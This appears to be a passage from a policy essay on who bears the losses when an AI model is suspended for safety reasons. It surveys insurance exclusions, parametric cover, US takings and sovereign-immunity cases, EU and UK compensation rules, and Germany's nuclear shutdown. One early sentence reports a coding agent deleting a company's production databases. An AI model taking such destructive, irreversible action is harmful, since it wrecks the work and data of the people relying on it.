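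These exclusions make little difference to a deployer's income during a suspension. General liability insurance pays when the insured business harms someone else, so it would not have replaced the deployer's own lost profits before 2026 either. A similar exclusion in a cyber policy would matter more. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, however, cyber insurers have instead been moving to confirm that they cover AI. The town council's Coalition policy, for example, has an added term confirming this, called an "affirmative AI endorsement".

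An insurance policy that covers accidents involving AI does not necessarily cover losses from precautions against them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS. A business insured against unintended system failures could try to claim for such an accident. If the developer had suspended the agent a day earlier, the business would have kept its data but might have had no claim for the work it could not do without the agent.

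Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers legal claims and other losses when an AI tool underperforms. Neither product is designed for a model that performs well and then becomes unavailable. For example, a developer might withdraw a model for helping criminals even though it meets every accuracy target in its policy.

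A large deployer might negotiate its own terms, but small deployers usually have to take the standard wording. For large deployers, Fenwick suggests individually drafted endorsements, extra layers of insurance to fill gaps in ordinary policies, and captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover its own risks. A captive can set money aside for a suspension, but unless it buys insurance from others, the loss stays within the same corporate group.

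### Grounding cover for aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers can buy insurance for something very like a precautionary suspension. Grounding cover, usually part of their product liability insurance, pays claims from airlines that cannot use their aircraft because a safety regulator has ordered them out of service. It typically covers an existing, alleged or suspected defect in aircraft of the same type, so the insurer may have to pay before anyone has established that the aircraft is dangerous. Under many cyber policies, by contrast, a government order of this kind would defeat the claim.

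The cover has limits that would matter for AI. It normally requires a mandatory order, so a manufacturer that advises airlines to stop flying before the regulator acts may have no cover for the first days. Some policies also require an accident first. The sums are also small compared with the losses from a long grounding. Boeing's 2019 accounts record $500 million of insurance towards compensating 737 MAX customers, about 6% of the total, and Boeing expected to bear the remaining $8.3 billion itself.

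An AI developer could buy similar cover, but liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes. Under current contracts and tort law, the developer would usually owe its deployers almost nothing for lost profits, so its insurer would pay almost nothing. For the cover to help, the developer would first have to promise compensation in its contracts, and the insurer would have to agree to cover that promise. A sublimit of, say, $50 million, shared equally among the 500 deployers in the 19-day example, would then give each of them $100,000, or 26% of the average loss.

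### When every customer claims at once

Insurers rely on most of their customers not having a loss in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 500 deployers, each with a one-in-ten chance of losing $380,000 in a given year. The average cost is again $38,000 a year per deployer, or $19 million in total. If the deployers all use different models and the suspensions are unrelated, the insurer can expect between 30 and 70 claims in almost any year, and 70 claims would cost $26.6 million.

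If all 500 use the same model, the average is still $19 million, but the insurer pays nothing in nine years out of ten and $190 million in the other. After collecting $19 million in premiums, it needs another $171 million ready in case the suspension comes in the first year. If investors want 8% a year for providing that money, the cost is $13.7 million, which raises the premium from $38,000 to about $65,000 before the insurer's expenses and profit. (An insurer that also covers storms and car accidents can use some of the same capital for those, so the real increase would be smaller.)

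The CrowdStrike outage came close to this pattern in some industries. It disrupted about a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, including every airline and roughly three-quarters of the top healthcare companies and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix advised insurers to reduce this risk by covering industries that rely on different service providers.

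An insurer could follow the same advice for AI. If the 500 deployers it insures were spread evenly across five developers, suspending one developer's model would cost it $38 million instead of $190 million. This works only if the suspensions are unrelated. Anthropic argued in June that rival models could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5. If a government suspended all the models for that reason, the insurer would again pay $190 million.

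Sublimits are a simpler way to protect the insurer. If it pays each deployer at most $100,000 for a supplier's failure, it owes at most $50 million for all 500, but the average deployer still bears $280,000 of its loss.

Insurers can also form a pool, in which each takes a share of every claim. Ten insurers sharing the $190 million equally would pay $19 million each. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers of catastrophic AI risks to need such a pool, as nuclear insurers did. His proposal covers harm to other people rather than income lost in a suspension, and it leaves the very largest risks to governments. The nuclear industry does have a precedent for insuring lost output, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, pays them a weekly sum when accidental damage keeps a reactor shut for a long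 time.

Fixed-payment policies, also called parametric insurance, pay an agreed amount when a measurable event occurs, which avoids arguments about the size of the loss. Companies already sell them for cloud outages. A policy might pay $15,000 for each day a model is unavailable after the first, for up to 14 days. In a 19-day suspension, the deployer would receive $210,000 without calculating its lost sales. An insurer that sold 500 of these policies would know in advance that one suspension could cost it at most $105 million.

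The payment will often differ from an individual deployer's actual loss. A deployer that lost $380,000 would still be $170,000 short. Another with a good fallback might lose only $6,000 a day, or $114,000 in total, and receive $96,000 more than it lost. The policy would also need to count a model as unavailable whatever the cause. If the insurer copied the words "unintentional and unplanned" from an ordinary cyber policy, it would exclude safety suspensions again.

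## Must a government compensate for a lawful suspension order?

In the United States, the government usually does not have to compensate for a lawful suspension order. The Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Courts can treat a very severe restriction as a taking of property, which lawyers call a regulatory taking. But they seldom do so when the government restricts something briefly to protect the public from danger, as most suspensions of an AI model would do. Customers of the suspended developer have an even weaker claim. Germany agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to the owners of nuclear plants it closed early, but none of that money was for the three-month precautionary shutdown that came first.

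### Is there property to take?

A court would first ask what the claimant owned. A developer would point to its model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright probably doesn't protect weights, because a mathematical process produces them and copyright requires a human author. Developers therefore treat them as trade secrets, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so weights probably count as property too.

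A suspension leaves the weights secret and in the developer's possession. The developer loses the income from one use of them, selling access to the public.

A deployer would have to base its claim on its contract. Courts treat contracts as property, but under the standard terms described earlier, the provider promises no uptime and reserves the right to suspend service. The deployer therefore has no right to uninterrupted access that a suspension order could take away.

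Even a deployer with a much better contract would have to distinguish its claim from *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for a year and told it not to supply Omnia. The Supreme Court denied Omnia compensation because the government had taken the steel, and Omnia's lost profits were only a consequence of that. A deployer's lost sales would likewise be a consequence of an order about the developer's model. So only the developer has much chance of winning a takings claim.

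### Seizing a model or switching it off

The court would then ask whether the government had appropriated the property or only restricted its use. The government almost always has to pay for an appropriation, however good its reasons. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had to hand over part of their crop to a reserve meant to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the raisins just as it would for land. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, even though access was limited to three hours a day on 120 days a year.

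An order to stop serving a model does neither of these things. If the government instead demanded a copy of the weights to run on its own computers, the developer could compare itself to the raisin growers. The government might reply that handing over the copy was a condition of permission to sell the model. The Supreme Court allowed a similar condition for pesticide data in *Monsanto*, though Musser notes that legal scholars disagree about how far this reasoning extends.

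A restriction can also count automatically as a taking if it destroys all the property's economic value. The Supreme Court created this rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), where a state had stopped a man from building on two beachfront plots. But the Court said that owners of goods other than land should know that a new regulation might make their property worthless. Judges have disagreed about whether the rule can ever protect trade secrets. When Massachusetts required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients, two appeals judges struck the law down in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). One applied the *Lucas* rule because publishing a secret destroys all its value as a secret. The other thought the rule covered only land and struck the law down on other grounds.

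A temporary ban doesn't count as a total loss, even for land. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that the ban was not automatically a taking, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended, but said that a court might be sceptical of a ban lasting more than a year.

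The reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* fits AI badly. A building plot is as useful after 32 months as it was before, but by then a leading AI model would be obsolete. It would make more sense to compare the length of a suspension with how long the model could have been sold.

### The three Penn Central factors

If no automatic rule applies, the court weighs three factors: the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The court has no formula for combining them. The factors come from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the owners of Grand Central Terminal lost their challenge to the city's refusal to allow an office tower above it.

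Danger to the public matters mainly to the third factor, and it has often led courts to rule for the government. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down ornamental cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the trees, although they were doing their owners no harm. In the 1970s, with the government's encouragement, a company spent over $200 million on a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. The government then stopped the project because it feared the spread of nuclear weapons. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that the government owed the company nothing, because nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public.

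The Supreme Court has also denied compensation to the owners of a lawful business that the government stopped for a reason unrelated to any danger the business posed. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for mining metals the military needed. The mine owners sued and lost in 1958, though the Court stressed that people must accept unusual burdens in wartime.

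### Rose Acre's eggs

A dispute over salmonella in eggs shows how the test works when a precaution turns out to have restricted mostly harmless goods. In the late 1980s, new evidence showed that hens could pass salmonella on inside the egg, whereas government experts had believed it could get in only through a cracked shell. In February 1990, the US Department of Agriculture issued emergency rules without the usual consultation. If investigators traced an outbreak to a farm and found the bacteria there, the farm could no longer sell whole eggs in other states and could sell them only for pasteurising, at a lower price.

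That autumn, investigators traced outbreaks that had sickened more than 400 people to three farms belonging to Rose Acre, a family business in Indiana, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Uneasy over eggs*. One or more of the farms were under restrictions for 25 months. Rose Acre had to divert 57.5 million dozen eggs, or 42.6% of the three farms' output. Whole eggs sold for an average of 59 cents a dozen during this time, while Rose Acre got about 47 cents for the diverted eggs it processed in its own plants and 41 cents for those it sold to others.

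Rose Acre sued for more than $21 million, including the cost of empty hen houses, cleaning, and buying eggs to fill its orders. In 2003, the trial court awarded it about $6.2 million, almost all of it for the diverted eggs. The judge thought the rules were misguided because nearly all the eggs were healthy. The parties' estimates ranged from one to 14 infected eggs in every 20,000. He also thought the government could have tested the eggs instead of the hens and their surroundings.

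In *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles most claims for money against the federal government, set the award aside and told the trial judge to reconsider. It pointed out that testing large numbers of eggs became practical only after the rules came in, and that the estimate of infected eggs came from a study published in 1998. The government needed only a reasonable connection between the rules and public safety, given what it knew at the time. If a court took the same view of an AI suspension, later evidence that the model was harmless would not by itself entitle the developer to compensation.

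The trial court ruled for Rose Acre again and awarded it about $5.4 million, or $8.7 million with interest and legal costs. The government appealed again. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009), and Rose Acre received nothing.

Much of the argument was about how to measure the loss. Without the restrictions, a dozen eggs from the three farms would have sold for an average of 57.6 cents and cost 55 cents to produce, leaving a profit of less than 3 cents. The restrictions cut the average price by about 6 cents, which was 10.6% of the eggs' value but more than twice the profit on them. The trial court had used the fall in profit, which it put at 219%. The Federal Circuit preferred the fall in value, because the percentage fall in profit depends on how thin the original margin was. If a product costs $3 to make and sells for $3.02, a two-cent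 fall in price wipes out the profit.

The judges did not think a 10% loss of value was severe. They compared it with the 13.1% loss, also uncompensated, that a shipping company suffered when Congress phased out single-hulled oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez spill. The second factor favoured Rose Acre, since the rules relied on new science that an egg producer could not have anticipated. The Justice Department challenged this finding in a conditional petition to the Supreme Court, *United States v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc*. But the third factor strongly favoured the government, because infected eggs could have killed people.

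By 2009, the trial judge's criticism of the rules mattered even less, because the Supreme Court had held in 2005 that a court deciding a takings claim should not ask whether a regulation is effective. An owner who thinks a rule is irrational has to challenge the rule itself. Rose Acre had already tried that and lost in 1992.

### A model suspended for 19 days or for good

In the 19-day example, the developer loses $2 million a day, or $38 million in total. If the model would have sold at that rate for a year before a newer one replaced it, it would have brought in $730 million. The developer therefore loses 5.2% of its revenue from the model, about half the percentage that Rose Acre lost. If the developer had expected a profit of $73 million and the suspension did not reduce its costs, it would lose 52% of its profit, but a court that followed *Rose Acre* would give that figure little weight.

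If the government instead suspended the model permanently after 30 days, the developer would lose $670 million, or 92% of the expected sales.

| Question | 19 days | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government appropriate the model? | No | No, unless it took the weights |
| Does the total-loss rule apply? | No | Probably not, because a model is not land |
| Economic impact | Slight | Severe |
| Developer's expectations | Disputed | Disputed, but stronger if the government had approved the model |
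| Character of the action | Favours the government if the danger was serious | The same |
| Likely result | No compensation | Probably no compensation, but a much closer case |

The 92% may overstate the loss. A developer that cannot sell a model to the public might still use it for its own research, train a successor with it or supply it to approved customers. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations before the general ban ended. The percentage would shrink further if the court considered all the developer's models together, as the government would probably urge.

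The developer's expectations would be harder to assess. Anthropic could have said in June that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, just as Rose Acre said that nobody had restricted eggs in this way before. However, AI companies have warned for years that their products could become dangerous. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Developers of later models will find it even harder to claim surprise, because they know what happened to Fable 5.

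### The argument over TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold the app to a company from a country that the United States does not regard as an adversary. TikTok argued in court that the law would take its property without compensation. That December, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected the claim because ByteDance could sell the business instead of closing it.

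Under a broader argument, the government would owe nothing even for a complete ban on TikTok, although the ban would destroy the entire value of its American business. The total-loss rule covers only land, so a court would have to weigh the *Penn Central* factors, and the owner's expectations should count heavily. An owner's reasonable expectations depend on whether governments have pursued the same aim before, and by similar means. The United States has long restricted trade to protect national security, and banning a foreign web service is much like banning an import, so no foreign company can reasonably expect to be immune from such restrictions.

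On this view, expectations should also decide the outcome when the factors conflict. If a total loss of value always required compensation, the government would have to compensate drug dealers whenever it banned a new drug.

This reasoning is less persuasive for an American developer selling to American customers, since nothing crosses a border. It does apply to foreign sales, because companies that trade abroad know that export controls exist. The argument would also require the government to identify the specific threat and explain how the ban addresses it, so that it can't use national security as an excuse for anything. By Anthropic's account, the June order gave no details of the threat, so it would fail that requirement.

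A developer could also distinguish the appeals court's decision. ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok because the objection was to its Chinese owner, but selling a dangerous model to another company would not make it safer.

### xAI and California's training-data law

The main takings claim by an AI developer so far concerns disclosure, not suspension. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general three days before the law took effect, arguing that its choice of data was a trade secret and that the law would destroy the secret without compensation. xAI asked the court to block enforcement rather than award money.

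xAI argued both that the law was automatically a taking and that it failed the *Penn Central* test. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought the company's best point was that the law also covers models released since 2022, before anyone knew they would have to disclose this information. But he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general summaries. If these satisfy the law, it is hard to see why xAI would have to reveal anything valuable. xAI had published a summary of its own the day after it sued.

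On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing what was special about its own data. It had not alleged, for example, that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

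A win for xAI would help establish that AI developers own property that the Fifth Amendment protects. It would be less helpful to a developer whose model the government had suspended, because publishing a secret destroys it permanently, while a suspended model stays secret and may go back on sale.

### The case for compensation

The Supreme Court has said that the Fifth Amendment exists to stop the government "from forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should bear. A precautionary suspension fits this description well, because one developer and its customers bear the losses from an order that reduces risk for everyone.

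The best precedent for a developer is *Yancey v. United States* (1990). The Agriculture Department quarantined poultry in Virginia to contain an outbreak of bird flu. Tests showed that the Yanceys' breeding turkeys were healthy, but the couple could not sell the hatching eggs in other states and did not know when the quarantine would end. They sold the flock for meat, and its value fell from $91,616 to $20,887. The Federal Circuit held that the government had to compensate them.

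A start-up might have only one model, which it expects to sell for 12 months. If the government suspended the model for nine of those months, the start-up would lose 75% of its expected sales, close to the Yanceys' loss. If the government also left similar models from larger companies on the market, and later found that the start-up's model was no more dangerous, the start-up could argue that the government had singled it out. Rose Acre could not argue this because the egg rules applied to almost every producer in the country. Anthropic might have made the same argument as the start-up in June. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities.

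The start-up could still lose. The Federal Circuit distinguished *Yancey* from *Rose Acre* because the strain of bird flu in *Yancey* threatened poultry and posed little risk to people. *Yancey* would therefore help a developer more if the government suspended its model for a commercial reason, such as protecting another industry, than if the government feared attacks on hospitals. The Supreme Court has also denied compensation for losses of 75% and more in land cases.

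Critics of *Rose Acre* have a point about how the judges measured the loss. Wade complains in *Of shoes and ships, eggs and farms* that neither the judges nor the parties seemed to know whether the case was about eggs or farms, or about lost income or lost value. Even a 10% fall in value can ruin a business with thin margins and a lot of debt. Rose Acre survived partly because it had six other farms, while a start-up with one model has nothing similar to fall back on.

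The usual objection to compensation is that governments would be reluctant to protect the public if they had to pay every business they restricted. The Federal Circuit relied on this concern in the oil tanker case. The objection is weaker against paying only in rare cases, such as a long suspension of one company's model that does not restrict its competitors.

### Why the order must be authorised

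A takings claim requires that the government had the power to do what it did. The Constitution lets the government take property but requires it to pay. If an official acts without any legal authority, courts generally treat the act as the official's own wrongdoing, not as a taking by the government. The owner can ask a court to cancel the order but cannot demand payment under the Fifth Amendment.

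This makes it awkward to challenge an order and claim compensation for it at the same time. Legion LegalTech argued in June that the government had exceeded its powers. That argument, if correct, would undermine any takings claim of its own. A federal statute also prevents the Court of Federal Claims, where large takings claims belong, from hearing a case while another court is considering a suit based on the same facts.

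Rose Acre first challenged the egg rules in the ordinary federal courts, which upheld them in 1992 and told it to take any request for compensation to the claims court. It filed there that October and waited more than 16 years for the final ruling, which few AI start-ups could afford to do.

The legal authority for the June order was uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on its power to require a licence for exports of sensitive technology. Sending a model's weights abroad would clearly be an export, but customers who use the model over the internet never receive them. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that federal agencies would need new legislation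 to run a general system for approving AI models.

However, a legal mistake does not always defeat a takings claim. The Federal Circuit has held that an action within an official's normal duties can count as authorised even if the official misread the law. Commerce Department officials routinely issue export orders, so a developer could argue that the June order was authorised even if remote access is not an export.

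A clear statute would settle whether the government has authority to suspend a model, but it could also weaken later claims for compensation. In *Monsanto*, the company had a reasonable expectation of secrecy only for data it submitted while the law guaranteed that such data would be kept secret. If Congress passed a law allowing the government to suspend dangerous models without payment, a developer that released a model afterwards would have little basis for saying it had expected to be paid. A law that guaranteed approved models two years on the market would strengthen a developer's claim.

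### Germany's nuclear shutdown

Germany's experience after the Fukushima disaster shows how much such a promise can be worth. In autumn 2010, the German parliament extended the lives of its nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident in Japan on 11 March 2011, the German government had the seven oldest reactors shut down for three months while it reviewed their safety. An eighth, at Krümmel, was already out of service. That summer, parliament reversed the extension, closed all eight permanently and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

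The three-month moratorium was a precautionary suspension. RWE, which owned the two reactors at Biblis, challenged the order against them. In 2013, the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled the order unlawful because the authorities had not given RWE a proper hearing and had not met the legal conditions for a shutdown. RWE then claimed €235 million in damages. E.ON and EnBW claimed about €380 million and €260 million for their own reactors, but regional courts dismissed both claims in 2016, largely because the companies had not challenged the orders at the time. The companies later dropped their claims over the moratorium as part of a wider agreement on nuclear waste.

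Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on the permanent closures on 6 December 2016. It held that parliament had not expropriated the companies, since the state had not acquired the plants. It also held that parliament could respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors. In the United States, a developer would probably have lost at this point. But German law also requires restrictions on property to be proportionate, and some are proportionate only if the state pays part of the cost.

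The court found two losses that the companies should not have to bear alone. A 2002 law had given each plant a fixed allowance of electricity to produce before closing. RWE and Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, could no longer produce their full allowances before the new closing dates. The companies had also invested in their plants after parliament extended the plants' operating lives in 2010, and some of that money was wasted. The court protected only investments made before the moratorium began in March 2011, since nobody could safely rely on the extension after that.

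The parties agreed on the amounts only in March 2021, after the Constitutional Court had found fault with parliament's first attempt to fix the law. Their settlement also ended an international arbitration in which Vattenfall had demanded about €4.7 billion.

| Loss | Compensation |
|---|---:|
| Electricity that Vattenfall could no longer produce under the 2002 law | €1,425 million |
| Electricity that RWE could no longer produce under the 2002 law | €860 million |
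| Wasted investments by EnBW, E.ON and RWE | €142.5 million |
| Profits expected from the 12-year extension | None |
| Output lost during the three-month moratorium | None |

The companies received €2.4 billion because of a law that was mostly valid, but nothing for a moratorium that a court had found unlawful in RWE's case. About 94% of the money was for electricity that the 2002 law had specifically allowed them to produce. AI developers have no comparable allowance. If Germany suspended a model for 19 days, its developer would probably bear the loss, as it would in the United States. The developer would have a better claim if the government had approved the model for several years, then banned it after seeing the developer spend money relying on that approval.

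## Who pays when a suspension turns out to be a mistake?

Businesses usually bear their own losses from a mistaken suspension, even if officials were careless. The US government is immune from most such claims, and EU law allows compensation only for a serious breach. Australia owes compensation for a 2011 ban on cattle exports, but only because a minister acted recklessly and beyond his powers. British councils must pay for certain unfounded safety notices even if they acted sensibly. A developer that suspends its own model by mistake can usually rely on its contract to avoid paying, though a dairy company had to pay one customer €105 million after a false alarm.

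### Unnecessary, careless and unauthorised orders

A government agency might test a model, conclude that it can help people make a dangerous virus, and order the developer to suspend it. The order was unnecessary if the test was sound but later research shows that the model's instructions would never have worked. It was careless if staff confused the results of two models, and unauthorised if the agency had power only over exports but stopped domestic sales as well.

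An order can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a careless test may give the right answer by luck, and an official may exceed his powers while stopping a dangerous system. Perez lists responsibility for a wrongful stop among the problems that people miss when they talk about an AI "kill switch". For now, general law determines who pays for the losses from such a stop.

| When must the government pay? | Sensible but unnecessary order | Careless order | Unauthorised order |
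|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Never, as a rule | Rarely | Rarely |
| European Union | Never, as a rule | If the breach is serious | If the breach is serious and the rule protects businesses |
| UK, notices under two safety statutes | Usually | If it was also unnecessary | If it was also unnecessary |
| UK, most other orders | Never, as a rule | Rarely | If the official knew or did not care |
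| Australia | Never, as a rule | Rarely | If the official knew or did not care |

### Two Chilean grapes

In March 1989, an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Chile that someone would inject cyanide into fruit bound for the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided the call was a hoax, but increased its inspections after a second call. GAO's *Food Tampering* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, says inspectors had examined about 1,200 crates when an inspector noticed three odd-looking grapes from a ship in Philadelphia.

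The FDA's Philadelphia laboratory mashed up two of the grapes without keeping any part of either back for checking, and found cyanide. A second laboratory, in Cincinnati, could not confirm the result from the leftover mash or the third grape. Without waiting for more tests, the head of the FDA stopped imports of Chilean fruit on 13 March and told grocers to clear it from their shelves. He lifted the import ban on 17 March.

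About 2,400 Chilean growers and exporters sued, along with shippers and importers. They claimed more than $210 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1995). The Chilean industry put the cost to the whole country at $333 million or more, a figure GAO did not check.

It is still unclear whether the ban was a mistake. Volokh (1996), in *Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay*, argues that the laboratory contaminated the grapes. The FDA found no cyanide in the rest of the crate or its packing, and Volokh says the poison would have dispersed during the two-week voyage. But GAO hired four outside experts to review the tests and concluded that the FDA had done them properly. It also cited studies showing that fruit can retain injected cyanide.

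The courts never settled this because of sovereign immunity, the rule that a government can be sued for money only where it has consented. In the Federal Tort Claims Act, Congress consented to many claims for negligence by federal employees, but not to claims based on a "discretionary function", which roughly means a decision involving judgement about public policy. This exception applies even if the official abused that discretion.

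The growers tried to avoid the exception by blaming the technicians. They argued that testing a grape is not a policy decision and that the technicians had ignored the FDA's own manual. In *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States of America* (1995), the Third Circuit voted seven to six to dismiss the case. The majority reasoned that the growers' losses came from the decision to ban the fruit. The head of the FDA knew that the laboratories disagreed and had to judge how much that mattered. To decide whether the careless testing had caused the ban, a court would have to ask what he would have done if the testing had been careful, and the exception exists to prevent that kind of inquiry.

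The growers' lawyer summed up the result for Volokh: "if you're sloppy and then stupid, you're off the hook."

The government may be more exposed to liability when careless staff miss a danger than when they wrongly report one. In *Appley Brothers v. United States* (1993), federal inspectors failed to notice that a grain warehouse was still short of stock. Farmers kept delivering grain and lost money when the warehouse lost its licence. A different appeals court let them sue, because the inspectors had broken a mandatory rule and their failure had kept the official in charge from making a decision. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that this decision was consistent with the grape ruling, and the Court declined to hear the grape growers' appeal.

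If CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, wrongly reported that a model was dangerous and a senior official then suspended it, the developer would be in the same position as the growers. The developer would have a better argument if a statute required suspension whenever a model failed a specified test, because the official would then have no discretion.

The exception protects officials acting within their authority, so an unauthorised order could also fall outside it. But the Act separately preserves immunity when an employee carefully carries out a statute or regulation, even an invalid one. The claimant must also show that a private person would be liable for the same conduct. Most deployers have lost only income, so this requirement again subjects them to the economic loss rule.

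### The wrong vegetable

In the spring of 2008, a rare strain of salmonella began making Americans ill. Interviews with patients pointed to raw tomatoes. On 7 June, with 145 known cases in 16 states, the FDA warned the whole country against eating certain types. Over the next month, investigators traced the outbreak to jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico, and the FDA withdrew the warning. The danger was real, with 1,220 infections linked to the outbreak by then, but the FDA had blamed the wrong food.

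The warning did list seven states whose tomatoes had no known link to the illness, including South Carolina. But neither FDA officials nor the news media mentioned these states when they discussed the outbreak. Seaside Farm, which was harvesting in South Carolina at the time, claimed that the warning had cut the value of its crop by $15,036,293.95. It complained that the FDA had not tested any tomatoes beforehand and that no tomato in the United States ever tested positive.

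In *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States of America* (2016), the Fourth Circuit held that the timing and wording of a warning are matters of discretion. Seaside had spent three years searching more than 25,000 pages of government documents for a binding rule that the FDA had broken. The manuals it found left officials free to adapt to each emergency. The court noted that the Act's separate exception for interference with contract rights might also bar the claim, but it did not need to decide. That exception could also hinder a deployer's claim that the government had interfered with its contract with a developer.

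Growers in three other states argued instead that the warning had taken their property. Their claims came to about $40 million, according to Food Safety News, and they said McDonald's and Walmart had cancelled orders immediately. They also lost, in the Federal Circuit's *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States*. Harvard Law School's *Seeing Red* (2016) explains that the court thought it important that the FDA had only provided information and had not banned any tomato sales.

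A government may therefore be even safer from claims if it persuades companies to stop selling something than if it orders them to. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Perez says OpenAI complied under protest and that the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements. If the government's concern had proved unfounded, OpenAI would have had no order to challenge.

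### What counts as a serious breach in the EU

A business can claim compensation from an EU institution or national government that breaks EU law if three conditions are met. The rule that officials broke must exist to protect people like the claimant, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have caused the loss. Where officials have wide discretion, a breach is sufficiently serious only if they "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits of that discretion.

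The Court of Justice applied this test to a precaution in *Bergaderm* (2000). The European Commission had restricted psoralens, ingredients of some sun creams, because it suspected they caused cancer. A French company that made one of these creams went into liquidation and sued the Commission. The Court rejected its claim.

A company may be unable to recover its losses even when the regulator had no power to issue the order. In 2000, the European Commission withdrew permission to sell several slimming drugs, and the EU courts cancelled the decision because the Commission had no power to make it. Artegodan, a German company, claimed about €1.4 million for lost sales. It lost its final appeal in 2012, partly because the rules dividing power between the Commission and national authorities are not meant to protect companies.

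Businesses have a stronger claim to compensation when the law leaves officials no choice. In *AGM-COS.MET* (2007), a Finnish official had said on television that an Italian company's vehicle lifts were dangerous, although the company had certified that they met EU safety rules. The Court held that Finland could be liable because a government that doubts a certified machine's safety has to follow a set procedure and has no discretion to obstruct sales in some other way.

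The EU's AI Act does not offer compensation for an unfounded restriction. When a national authority restricts an AI system, authorities in other countries can object, and the Commission then has up to six months to decide whether the restriction is justified. If the Commission decides it is not, the authority must withdraw the restriction. To be compensated for sales lost in the meantime, the developer would need to meet the general EU test or find a claim under national law. Either would be difficult if the authority had acted carefully, because the Act leaves authorities to judge what counts as a risk.

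### British safety notices

British courts are normally as reluctant as American ones to make a regulator pay for a careless mistake. In 1998, a health authority persuaded a magistrate to close a nursing home near Nottingham immediately, without warning the owners. A tribunal later found the closure unjustified, but by then the business was ruined. In *Trent Strategic Health Authority v Jain* (2009), the House of Lords held that the authority owed the owners no duty of care, because its powers existed to protect the residents.

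Parliament has made exceptions for some local safety notices. Under section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a council that reasonably suspects a product of breaking safety rules can stop its sale for up to six months. If the product broke no safety rule, the council must compensate anyone with an interest in the goods for losses caused by the notice, unless that person's own neglect or default led to the notice. Claimants do not have to show that the council was careless.

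Section 12 of the Food Safety Act 1990 is even more favourable to the business. A food officer who sees an imminent risk to health can close a kitchen immediately. The council must compensate the owner unless it applies to a court within three days and the court agrees that the risk existed when the officer served the notice. A council that misses the deadline has to pay even if the kitchen was dangerous. Under both Acts, an arbitrator settles any dispute about the compensation.

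It is unclear how often councils have paid, but the prospect of paying has not stopped them from using the powers. Birmingham City Council served a section 14 notice on the chocolate maker Ferrero after a child choked to death on a toy from one of its eggs. Ferrero asked the High Court to cancel the notice, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 1991 that the company should have used the Act's own appeal procedure.

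The right to compensation also depends on who issues the order. Section 13 of the Food Safety Act lets ministers ban food nationwide and doesn't require them to pay compensation. In 1998, the health secretary used it to ban all cheese from one Somerset maker after a boy became seriously ill. A firm that had bought some of the cheese to mature it argued that he should have left the matter to local officers, whose powers come with a duty to compensate. The firm lost in the Court of Appeal in *Eastside Cheese* (1999).

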